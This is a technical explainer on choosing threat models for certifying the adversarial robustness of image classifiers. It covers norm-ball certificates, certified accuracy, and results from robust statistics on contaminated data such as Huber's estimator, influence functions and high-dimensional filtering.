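# Choosing Threat Models for Certifying the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Classifiers

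## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction on a given input stays the same under every alteration in a stated set. That set is the threat model, which specifies what may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows when choosing the change. The proof covers only alterations in that set, so a reader can't tell what a certificate guarantees without knowing the threat model.

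### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Its input is a vector, a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural classifier passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums, with simple non-linear functions in between, to compute a score for each label. It returns the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network labels a large collection of example pictures well.

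Such networks can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly labelled image that would produce a label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0% on the networks they targeted. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

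*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still deals with pairs of images that look the same to people but that a network classifies differently.

### Measuring a change

To prove anything about small changes, somebody has to define "small". Write δ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Researchers mostly use one of four measures of δ:

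- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the list
- ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line length (square the changes, add them up, take the root)
- ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes
- ℓ0, the count of numbers that change at all, however far each one moves

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one. All inputs within distance r of an original input form a norm ball of radius r. For an input of two numbers, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a circle and the ℓ∞ ball a square, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods.

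Each measure suits a different kind of attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving each input value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. This change is tiny in ℓ∞ although it affects the whole picture. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A limit of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). An ℓ0 limit of one lets the attacker change a single input value by any amount. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests ℓ0 over ℓ∞ for inputs made of on/off features.

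### Why a proof, and what kind

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker can find such failures by searching for them deliberately. Running the known attacks is a better test, but a pass shows only that those attacks failed, and researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with stronger attacks.

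A certificate takes the choice of attack out of the argument. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r in a chosen norm, it is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

Li and colleagues recast certification as a minimization. For each rival class, they subtract the rival's score from the score of the true class (the winning class, if the picture is correctly labelled) and find the smallest value of this difference anywhere in the ball. If that minimum is positive for every rival, no change within the ball can alter the label.

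A certification method is *sound* if it never certifies an input whose label some permitted change would alter. It is *complete* if it certifies every input for which no such change exists. Solving the minimization exactly gives both properties. Computing only a lower bound on the gap keeps soundness but usually loses completeness, so the method may fail to certify robust inputs and understate the network's robustness. Most practical methods are incomplete because complete verification of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, and the running time can become impractically long as the network grows. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, also weakens soundness. Because it estimates the vote by sampling, its certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

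### Certified accuracy already mixes two quantifiers

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that hold a certificate at that radius. Cohen and colleagues reported these approximate values for smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
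|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These numbers are historical, but newer ones can be read the same way. In the top row, 49% of photographs get the right label and are certified to keep it under every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below 0.5. Another 18% get the right label without this certificate, though some of them may also be robust.

People often call such a figure a worst-case guarantee, and that is half true. It is worst-case over perturbations and average over pictures. The loss that Carlini and colleagues write down for this setting, the adversarial risk, has the same two layers:

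E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the true label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Inside the brackets the attacker picks the worst change for each picture; outside them, nature draws the pictures. The order matters. If the attacker had to settle on one δ and add it to every picture, accuracy under attack could only be higher.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the expected share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on the classifier's average accuracy under any attack limited to radius r. The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart and that the true label does not change within r of each natural input. It also assumes that the inputs are drawn from the natural distribution before the attacker perturbs them. An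 attacker who can choose which picture to submit will choose one without a certificate, and the average accuracy guarantee does not protect against this.

Researchers can also average certified radii. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concerns the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong predictions counted as zero. This mean is 0.5 whether ten inputs each have radius 0.5 or one has radius 5 and the other nine have radius 0. Each positive radius is a worst-case guarantee for its input, but the mean doesn't show how many inputs have one.

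### One classifier, three certificates

A linear classifier shows how much a certificate depends on the norm, because its certificates are exact and take one line to compute. Let the input be two real numbers, x₁ and x₂. The score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and the label is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose an input scores 10.

A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, so the attacker needs the smallest perturbation that makes this sum reach −10. With an ℓ∞ limit of r, the attacker can change both numbers by r, which lowers the score by 3r + 4r = 7r. With an ℓ1 limit, the attacker does best to change only the second number, which has the larger weight, and the score falls by 4r. With an ℓ2 limit, the best direction is directly opposite the weight vector, and the score falls by √(3² + 4²) r = 5r.

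| Norm | Fall in score per unit of r | Certified radius | Change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−10/7, −10/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Every change shorter than the certified radius leaves the label at A. In general, the radius is the score divided by the *dual* norm of the weights, which is their ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker, their ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker and their largest entry for an ℓ1 attacker. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives short proofs for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and extends them to several classes. Under ℓ0 this input has no certificate, because a large enough change to either number alone flips the label.

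None of the three regions (the diamond, the circle and the square) contains another, so ranking these certificates by size doesn't show that the model is "most robust" in ℓ1. For example, the square includes a move of 1.4 in both coordinates but the diamond doesn't, and only the diamond includes a move of 2.4 in one coordinate.

The same input also shows what happens when a guarantee need not cover every perturbation. For perturbations of ℓ2 length 2.5 in a uniformly random direction, about one direction in five flips the label. A guarantee for 75% of directions therefore holds at that length, although a worst-case guarantee does not. A guarantee about the *average* score holds at any length but is nearly uninformative, because the random changes cancel and the average stays at 10.

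The gap between "all" and "most" is modest for an input of two numbers but much larger for a photograph. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that, for a linear classifier with typical weights, random noise must be about √d times as long, in ℓ2 norm, as the worst-case change to alter the label, up to constants, where d is the number of input values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. They find similar behaviour in deep networks, whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to natural images. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that an attacker can match the signs of thousands of tiny changes to the signs of the weights so that all of them push the score the same way, whereas random changes mostly offset one another.

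### Stable, not correct

The certificate in the linear example would hold even if A were the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at x remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. This classifier earns a certificate everywhere, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy would be 10% at any radius.

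A certificate can hold for a wrong prediction, so certified accuracy counts a certified prediction only if it is correct. This can be checked on a test set, which has true labels. In use there are no true labels, and the certificate alone cannot distinguish a correct prediction from a stable mistake, which matters for security claims. Definitions of robustness differ on whether the label must be correct. Li and colleagues require the true label, while Brau and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues require only that the label stay constant around a point.

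### What a threat model has to settle

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. Claims about attacks also need a threat model. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because the success rates of a backdoor (a flaw that an attacker plants during training and triggers later) and of a sticker that degrades performance measure different risks.

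If a certificate shows that no change to a test input within the ball alters the label, it does not matter which wrong label the attacker wants or whether the attacker has studied the weights. Knowledge matters more when the attacker corrupts training data, because an attacker who sees the clean data before choosing what to replace can do more damage than one who must choose without seeing it.

The remaining choices are easiest to make in roughly this order:

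1. How to count corruption: as a share η of the data that may be replaced by anything at all, as in the Huber contamination of robust statistics, or as a distance r that each input may move. With a share, one must also decide whether the attacker sees the data first.
2. Where the corruption enters, in the training data or in the inputs that the finished model receives.
3. For corrupted training data, whether the proof should cover the trained model's overall error or its individual predictions.
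4. For altered test images, which norm and which radius match the changes that matter.
5. Whether any method can certify that ball for the network in question, and at what price in accuracy and computing time.
6. Whether a norm ball is the right shape in the first place. A sticker or a small rotation can move an image a long way in pixel distance without changing what it shows.
7. Whether the guarantee has to cover all perturbations, or whether most of them, or the average, will do.
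8. How to word the resulting claim so that somebody else can check it.

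## How robust statistics describes corrupted data

Robust statistics studies how to learn about a population when some of the data are wrong. In its threat models, a share η of the observations may be anything at all, and the rest come from the distribution that the statistician wants to learn about. The same mathematics applies whether the bad data come from innocent curation errors or deliberate poisoning. Peter Huber founded the theory in 1964. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits him with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of the "approximate validity of a parametric model".

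### Adding, removing and replacing data

Let P be the clean distribution. Under Huber contamination, every observation comes from the mixture (1−η)P + ηH, where the attacker chooses H. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) allows the attacker to choose H based on both P and the estimation algorithm. The attacker must still choose H before the data are drawn, and the corrupted points are independent draws from H. In a sample of n, the number of corrupted points is random and averages ηn, but it has no fixed cap, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out.

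A Huber attacker can only add data. If trams appear in 5% of the pictures in a collection and η = 0.05, trams keep at least 95% of their original share, because Huber contamination scales the clean distribution down evenly.

A total-variation neighbourhood lets the attacker remove data as well as add it. The attacker may choose any distribution within total-variation distance η of P, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. At η = 0.05, one such distribution contains no trams. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that this model is strictly stronger than Huber's.

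In the strong contamination model, the attacker sees all n clean observations drawn from P, then replaces up to ηn of them with arbitrary points. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces the models from Huber's mixture in 1964 through total variation in 1965 to strong contamination in 2016. Learning theorists had already studied much the same attacker under the name "nasty noise".

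In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) compare attackers who may make the same kinds of change to a sample but differ in whether they see it first. They prove that any algorithm that works against an attacker who doesn't see the sample also works against one who does, provided that the statistician collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random subset of it. The required sample size grows at most polynomially, but their bound is of order n⁴, where n is the number of observations the algorithm needs. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 observations, that means a trillion, before constants and logarithms.

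Some of that growth is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown subset of m possible values from data spread evenly over it, while an attacker deletes observations. They show that about √m observations are enough against a blind attacker, but about m are needed against a sighted one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap is smaller for other tasks, such as deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the two attackers require comparable sample sizes for this task once η is rescaled slightly.

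Blanc and Valiant define each attacker by a penalty for changing one observation into another and a limit on the average penalty. In the strong model, every replacement has a penalty of 1/η, however far the point moves. A penalty of zero for moves up to distance r and infinity for longer moves would instead describe a norm ball around every observation. The definition therefore covers both attackers limited in how many points they corrupt and attackers limited in how far they move each point, although the statistical results below concern the first kind.

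### What contamination does to a mean and a median

Suppose the clean data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown centre, which is the *location parameter* to estimate. If the true centre is 0, η = 0.1, and the attacker places all of H at 1,000, the average of the contaminated distribution is 100. Moving H farther out moves the average farther from 0, so the error has no limit.

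The median behaves differently. The attacker does best to put all the corrupted mass on one side, say far to the right. The new median is the point b with half the total mass to its left, so

(1−η)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−η))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At η = 0.1 the fraction is 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556 and b ≈ 0.14. It makes no difference whether the corrupted points sit at 3 or at 3 million. The largest shift that contamination can cause in the limit of unlimited data is the *maximum bias* of the estimator.

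No other estimator can guarantee a smaller error here. Two normal distributions centred at −0.14 and 0.14 overlap so much that an attacker who supplies 10% of the data can turn both into exactly the same mixture by adding the mass each one lacks. Even someone who knows that mixture exactly can't tell which normal distribution it came from, so any single estimate of the centre is wrong by at least 0.14 for one of them. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, reaches the same bound by a related argument for estimators that shift along with the data.

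So more data eventually stops helping. With 10,000 observations, sampling noise gives the median a standard error of about 0.013, far below the 0.14 that contamination can add. An estimator is *consistent* if its error goes to zero as the sample grows, and no estimator is consistent in these models at a fixed η. However, *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* considers a less adversarial model for regression in which consistent estimation is possible even when most observed data are outliers.

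The figure of 0.14 applies to Huber's model. An attacker who can also remove data can move 10% of the mass from the left to the right, which shifts the median to the point b where Φ(b) = 0.6.

| Model, with η = 0.1 | What the attacker may do | When the attacker chooses | Largest shift of the median, large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Add data | Before the draw | 0.14 |
| Total variation | Add and remove data | Before the draw | 0.25 |
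| Strong contamination | Replace data points | After seeing the sample | 0.25 |

For this estimator, letting the adversary delete data nearly doubles the damage, while letting it see the sample adds nothing in the limit. A claim of "10% contamination" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contamination model.

Bias measures the damage at a given η, and the *breakdown point* is the smallest contaminated fraction at which the damage becomes unlimited. For the mean, one bad observation is enough. In a sample of 101, an attacker must replace at least 51 points to move the median without limit. Loh instead reports the largest fraction at which the damage stays limited, so her figures are lower by 1/n, with 0 for the mean. In large samples the median's breakdown point approaches 50%, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data. A trimmed mean, which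 discards a fraction α of the observations at each end before averaging, has a breakdown point of α.

### Huber's minimax estimator

The median protects against corruption, but when the data are clean, its variance in large samples is π/2 ≈ 1.57 times that of the mean, so it needs about 57% more observations for the same precision. Huber looked for a compromise by minimizing the worst-case variance. In this version of the problem, H must be symmetric about the true centre, so the attacker cannot introduce bias and can only increase the variance.

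The candidates are *M-estimators*. Each has a score function ψ, and the estimate T is the value that solves

ψ(x₁ − T) + ψ(x₂ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0.

With ψ(t) = t the solution is the mean. With ψ(t) equal to the sign of t it is the median. Huber's solution follows the mean's score near zero and clips it at a constant k:

ψ(t) = max(−k, min(k, t)).

An observation within k of the estimate T counts in full, and a more distant one counts as if it were exactly k away. For example, the six values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 60 have a mean of 10 and a median of 0.25. With k = 1.4, the last value contributes 1.4 to the sum of deviations from T and the other five contribute −5T. The sum must be zero, so T = 0.28. Changing 60 to 6 million does not change this estimate.

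To prove that clipping is the best choice, Huber found the attacker's best reply. The *least favourable distribution* has density

f₀(x) = (1−η)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1−η)φ(k)e^(−k(|x|−k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. It is the scaled-down normal in the middle, with exponential tails attached. The total probability has to be 1, and this requirement fixes k:

(1−η)[1 − 2Φ(−k) + 2φ(k)/k] = 1.

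Rearranging gives the equation found in textbooks,

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = η/(1−η).

For η = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0526 and k is about 1.40. If the statistician expects only 1% contamination, k rises to about 1.95. At 10% it falls to 1.14 and at 20% to 0.86, so the rule moves toward the median as the expected contamination increases.

The proof works because neither the statistician nor the attacker can improve alone. For any M-estimator, the large-sample variance (multiplied by n) is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². Once the statistician has clipped at k, the attacker maximizes this ratio by placing all the contamination beyond k, where ψ² takes its maximum and the slope ψ′ is zero, as the density f₀ does. Moving the contamination farther out doesn't increase the variance, so the worst case doesn't need especially heavy tails. If the data come from f₀, the most precise estimator is maximum likelihood,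 whose score is the clipped ψ. Clipping is therefore *minimax*, meaning that it attains the smallest worst-case variance.

Working out the formulas for η = 0.05 gives these values:

| Estimator | Variance, clean data | Worst variance, symmetric contamination | Largest shift, one-sided contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 | 0.07 |

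Huber's estimator loses about 5% of efficiency on clean data and caps the worst-case variance at 1.26. That cap assumes symmetric contamination, which a real attacker has no reason to produce. The last column shows that the median has the smaller bias under one-sided contamination, so "minimax" means little unless the loss is specified. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) drops the symmetry assumption and optimizes bias and variance together.

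The theorem also assumes that the scale of the clean data is known. A cut-off of 1.40 means 1.40 standard deviations, but analysts must estimate the standard deviation from the same contaminated sample. Loh describes this as a much harder problem, with a theory that is far from complete. Clipping also works for other tasks, including Huber's robust test between two distributions, which clips the likelihood ratio.

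### Influence functions

Frank Hampel approached robustness by asking how an estimate responds to a very small amount of contamination at a single point. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the object he studies as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Write T(F) for the value an estimator settles on with unlimited data from a distribution F, and Δₓ for a distribution with all its mass at x. The influence function is

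IF(x; T, F) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

If F has mean μ, the contaminated distribution has mean (1−t)μ + tx. Subtracting μ and dividing by t gives x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. A tiny share of the data can therefore shift the mean by any amount if it lies far enough from μ.

If the extra mass is at a point x above the median m, the new median b solves (1−t)F(b) = 1/2, the same equation as in the worst case above. Differentiating this equation at t = 0 gives an influence of 1/(2f(m)), where f is the density of F. A point below the median has influence −1/(2f(m)). At the standard normal, the influence is therefore +1.25 or −1.25, however far x is from the median.

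The largest absolute value of the influence function is the *gross-error sensitivity*. At the standard normal, it is infinite for the mean, 1.25 for the median, and about 1.67 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.40. Averaging the square of the influence function over F gives the estimator's large-sample variance (again multiplied by n), so the influence function describes both the damage from outliers and the precision on clean data. Hampel's optimality problem minimizes this variance subject to a cap on the gross-error sensitivity. For the centre of a normal distribution, the solution is again Huber's clipped score.

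A derivative is a local quantity, and using it to predict the effect of a substantial share of bad data is an extrapolation. The median makes the error easy to see, since the exact answer under Huber contamination is available:

| η | Exact largest shift | Influence-function estimate, 1.25η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.313 |
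| 0.40 | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 0.50 | unlimited | 0.627 |

According to a rule of thumb that Loh reproduces from the textbook by Hampel and colleagues, the extrapolation tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The table roughly fits this rule. The estimates in it are always at or below the true worst case, which is the dangerous direction for an error, and they are still finite at η = 0.5, when the median has already broken down. An influence function alone can't certify anything at a fixed η, and the same caution applies to influence functions for neural networks.

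In linear regression, an observation's influence is the product of two factors, one that depends on its residual (the gap between the observed response and the prediction) and one that depends on its input. Clipping the residual bounds only the first factor. Loh shows that an observation with an extreme input can still have unlimited influence unless the estimator also gives such inputs less weight. An attacker allowed to corrupt inputs as well as labels can exploit this.

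### What goes wrong in high dimension

So far each observation has been one number. When each observation has d numbers, the obvious way to extend the median is to take the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker can push every coordinate's median in the direction that increases its error, all at once. If each median moves by 0.14, the ℓ2 error is 0.14√d.

At the photograph size used earlier, where √d is about 388, 10% Huber contamination can produce an error of about 54 times one coordinate's standard deviation, compared with 0.14 times when d = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by order η√d.

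Throwing away points that look too far from the centre also doesn't help. A typical draw from a d-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction lies about √d from the centre, because d small deviations add up. The attacker can put the bad points at that same distance, all in one direction. Each point then looks ordinary, but together they shift the average by η√d.

John Tukey's median avoids the factor √d. The depth of a candidate centre is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. This definition uses cuts in every direction, whereas the coordinate-wise median uses only the axes. For normal data under strong contamination, Loh bounds the Tukey median's error by Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2η) plus a sampling term that vanishes as the sample grows. With η = 0.1, the first term is about 0.52 in any dimension.

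Computing it is NP-hard in general. Kamath (2025) writes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that every method known before 2016 either needed time exponential in d or had an error that grew polynomially with d. He quotes Huber complaining in 1997 that the proposed techniques could not handle a data matrix of about 2,000 by 50.

### How the efficient algorithms work

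In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues and a second group, Lai, Rao and Vempala, found solutions to this problem. The first group's algorithm runs in polynomial time and, for normal data, has an error of order η√log(1/η), plus the usual sampling error of order √(d/n). The second group's error still grows slowly with dimension, with a term of order η√log d.

The key observation is that outliers must act together to move an average far, and that doing so increases the variance. Suppose a fraction η of the points is corrupted and shifts the average by s in some direction. Those points must lie an average of about s/η from the true centre in that direction, so they add at least η(s/η)² = s²/η to the variance. With η = 0.1 and a shift of 1, the added variance is 10, whereas clean data would have a variance of about 1. Outliers scattered in random directions don't cause such an increase in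 any one direction, but they mostly cancel out and do little harm.

The resulting procedure, called filtering, goes as follows:

1. Compute the average of the data and their covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would show, return the average.
4. Otherwise project the data onto that direction, find a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than the clean distribution allows, remove them, and start again.

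Filtering also removes some clean points, but this does no serious harm as long as each round removes more corrupted points than clean ones. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a version of filtering for strong contamination whose running time is nearly linear in the size of the data set.

Diakonikolas and Kane call the fact behind step 3 a certificate for the empirical mean. If the contaminated data has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, its average lies within a constant times δ + √(ηλ) of the true mean. One can compute λ from the contaminated data, but δ comes from an assumption about the clean data called *stability*. After removing any fraction η of the clean points, the remaining points must have an average within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/η of 1 in every direction. Nobody can check this on data that an attacker has already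 altered, so the guarantee against corruption depends on an unverified assumption about the clean data.

Some trust of this kind is unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Kane give a family of distributions on the real line, each with a single point of probability η at its mean. Without corruption, the mean is easy to find because it is the first value to appear twice. An attacker who may replace a share η of the sample can remove the observations at the mean, and with them all information about it.

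The achievable error also depends on the assumptions made about the clean data. The last column of the next table omits constants and sampling error.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the achievable error | Value at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | η | 0.010 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, same covariance | η√log(1/η) | 0.021 |
| Bounded fourth moments, same covariance | η^(3/4) | 0.032 |
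| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η | 0.100 |

Efficient algorithms achieve the error bounds in the last three rows up to constant factors. In the first row, they come within a factor of √log(1/η) of the bound, and Kamath cites evidence that no efficient method can remove this factor under strong contamination. For the weakest assumption, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) gives the first efficient algorithm whose sampling error also grows as slowly with the required confidence as it would for light-tailed data.

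### What a transfer to images would need

All of these guarantees require many observations, most of them clean. They can therefore apply to a training set but not to a single test picture, because the contaminated share of one observation is either 0% or 100%. Treating the picture's pixels as the sample doesn't solve this, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent. An attacker who imperceptibly changes every training picture has altered 100% of the data, which exceeds the breakdown point of any estimator described here, even if each change is harmless.

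The required sample is also large in high dimension. For light-tailed data, Diakonikolas and Kane require on the order of d/η² samples. With d = 150,528 and η = 0.1, that is about 15 million photographs, ignoring constant factors.

The clean distribution must also have a known structure, and raw pixels fit the standard assumptions badly. Suppose overall brightness varies between pictures, so that all the pixels rise and fall together with standard deviation s. The variance in that direction is ds². The last row of the table assumes a variance of at most 1 in every direction. For a general bound σ², the error is of order σ√η, and here σ is at least s√d, so the error bound regains the factor of √d that the better estimators avoid. Rescaling the data would help if the covariance were known. But according to Kamath's bounds, learning the covariance under contamination takes a sample of order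 d² even for normal data, and d² for these photographs is about 23 billion.

Finally, the *estimand*, the quantity that the statistician wants, must be defined independently of the contamination. The mean of P and a classifier's error rate on pictures drawn from P both meet this requirement. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes robust statistics as correcting contamination that happened before a decision, with the loss measured on the clean population. With images, it can be hard to say what P is. If 3% of the sevens in a collection of handwritten digits have a crossbar, they might be errors or another way to write a seven. Diakonikolas and Kane contrast their setting with agnostic learning, in which the learner has to fit all the data, including odd cases. Someone has to decide whether crossed sevens belong to P before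 a bound on the error is meaningful, and that question can't be settled by filtering the data alone.

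## Deciding where the corruption enters: training data or test inputs

Contamination and norm balls can each describe corruption of either training data or test inputs. To evaluate each threat model at test time, we can let an adversary corrupt the images given to a trained classifier and compute the worst-case error rate.

### A finished classifier under contaminated test data

Let R be the classifier's clean error, the share of pictures from P that it labels wrongly. Under Huber contamination the pictures come from (1−η)P + ηH instead. The clean part contributes (1−η)R to the error rate. The attacker does best to fill H with pictures that the classifier gets wrong, which adds η, so the worst error rate is

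(1−η)R + η.

With R = 0.05 and η = 0.10, the worst error rate is (1 − η)R + η = 0.045 + 0.10 = 0.145. This is the same for every classifier with a clean error of 5%, even if one changes its label when each pixel moves by 0.007 and another withstands ten times as much. In the total-variation model, the worst error rate is R + η, or 0.15, because the attacker can remove pictures the classifier labels correctly and leave its mistakes in place.

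Classifiers therefore rank by clean error alone, and measuring R on a clean test set leaves nothing to certify. Two of the smoothed ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested have clean accuracies of 67% and 44%. At η = 0.10, their worst-case error rates are about 40% and 60%. The second classifier has certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 for 12% of the photographs, but these don't affect its worst-case error, so anyone choosing between the two under this threat model would always take the first.

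The formula depends on a few conditions:

- The attacker needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who may choose labels as well as pictures can attach a wrong label to anything. If the labels have to be true, one real mistake is enough, because the attacker can submit the same picture again and again. Any classifier with R above zero makes such a mistake.
- If the attacker picks the picture but nature draws the label, the worst error may be smaller. Suppose experts disagree about smudged digits, and every picture has at least a 60% chance of a label that matches the classifier's. Then H contributes at most 0.4η, and the total falls from 0.145 to 0.085. Classifiers with the same R can now differ, because their worst pictures differ.
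- The attacker has to know the classifier well enough to find a mistake.
- The loss has to count mistakes. Cross-entropy, the penalty that most networks minimize in training, has no upper limit, so neither does its worst average under contamination.

Huber's minimax theory doesn't make this threat model more useful for an image classifier, which has to decide from one picture. His robust test between two distributions clips the likelihood ratio. For a single observation, with equally common classes and the same η for both, the clipped ratio is above 1 exactly when the original ratio is, so clipping changes no decisions. Clipping helps when a test combines many observations, because it keeps any one of them from outweighing the rest.

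### Norm balls as neighbourhoods of distributions

A norm ball can also define a set of test distributions, so we can compare it directly with contamination. The *∞-Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest r that lets us rearrange the first into the second without moving any probability mass farther than r. In this section, each input keeps its label when it moves, so the rearrangement happens within each class.

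R(r) denotes the adversarial risk at radius r under 0-1 loss, so R(0) = R. R(r) equals the classifier's highest error rate over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance r of P.

If an attacker replaces each picture with the worst one in its ball of radius r, P becomes a new distribution on which the classifier's error rate is R(r). No picture has moved more than r, so the new distribution is in the neighbourhood. The worst error rate over the neighbourhood is therefore at least R(r).

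For the other half, let Q be any distribution in the neighbourhood. Pictures from P can be paired with pictures from Q so that the two members of a pair are never more than r apart. Such a pairing is called a *coupling*. (The definition of the neighbourhood only gives couplings with distances arbitrarily close to r, but a limit of these achieves r itself.) If the classifier errs on the Q member of a pair, that member is a successful attack on the P member. The error rate on Q therefore can't exceed R(r).

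Pydi and Jog (2019) make roughly this argument in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. They let the attacker choose each altered picture at random, which gives no advantage over the best fixed choice in the cases that matter here. The expected loss depends only on the altered pictures and their labels, so it is the same whether somebody changed individual pictures or the whole source drifted. A certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore also covers a change of camera, if the change amounts to moving every picture by less than 0.5.

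The first half of the proof tacitly requires the attacker's choices to form a measurable function, so that probabilities are well defined. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that expanding a Borel decision region by r can produce a set that is not Borel. They fix the definitions and prove the equality for any Lebesgue-measurable decision region in Euclidean space, with a version for general losses. The problem doesn't arise for networks built from weighted sums and piecewise-linear functions, because their decision regions have finitely many flat sides.

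### The link with robust hypothesis testing

Huber studied robust hypothesis testing, the problem of deciding between two classes when each class's distribution is known only up to a neighbourhood. Pydi and Jog show that adversarial classification with two classes is the same problem with ∞-Wasserstein neighbourhoods.

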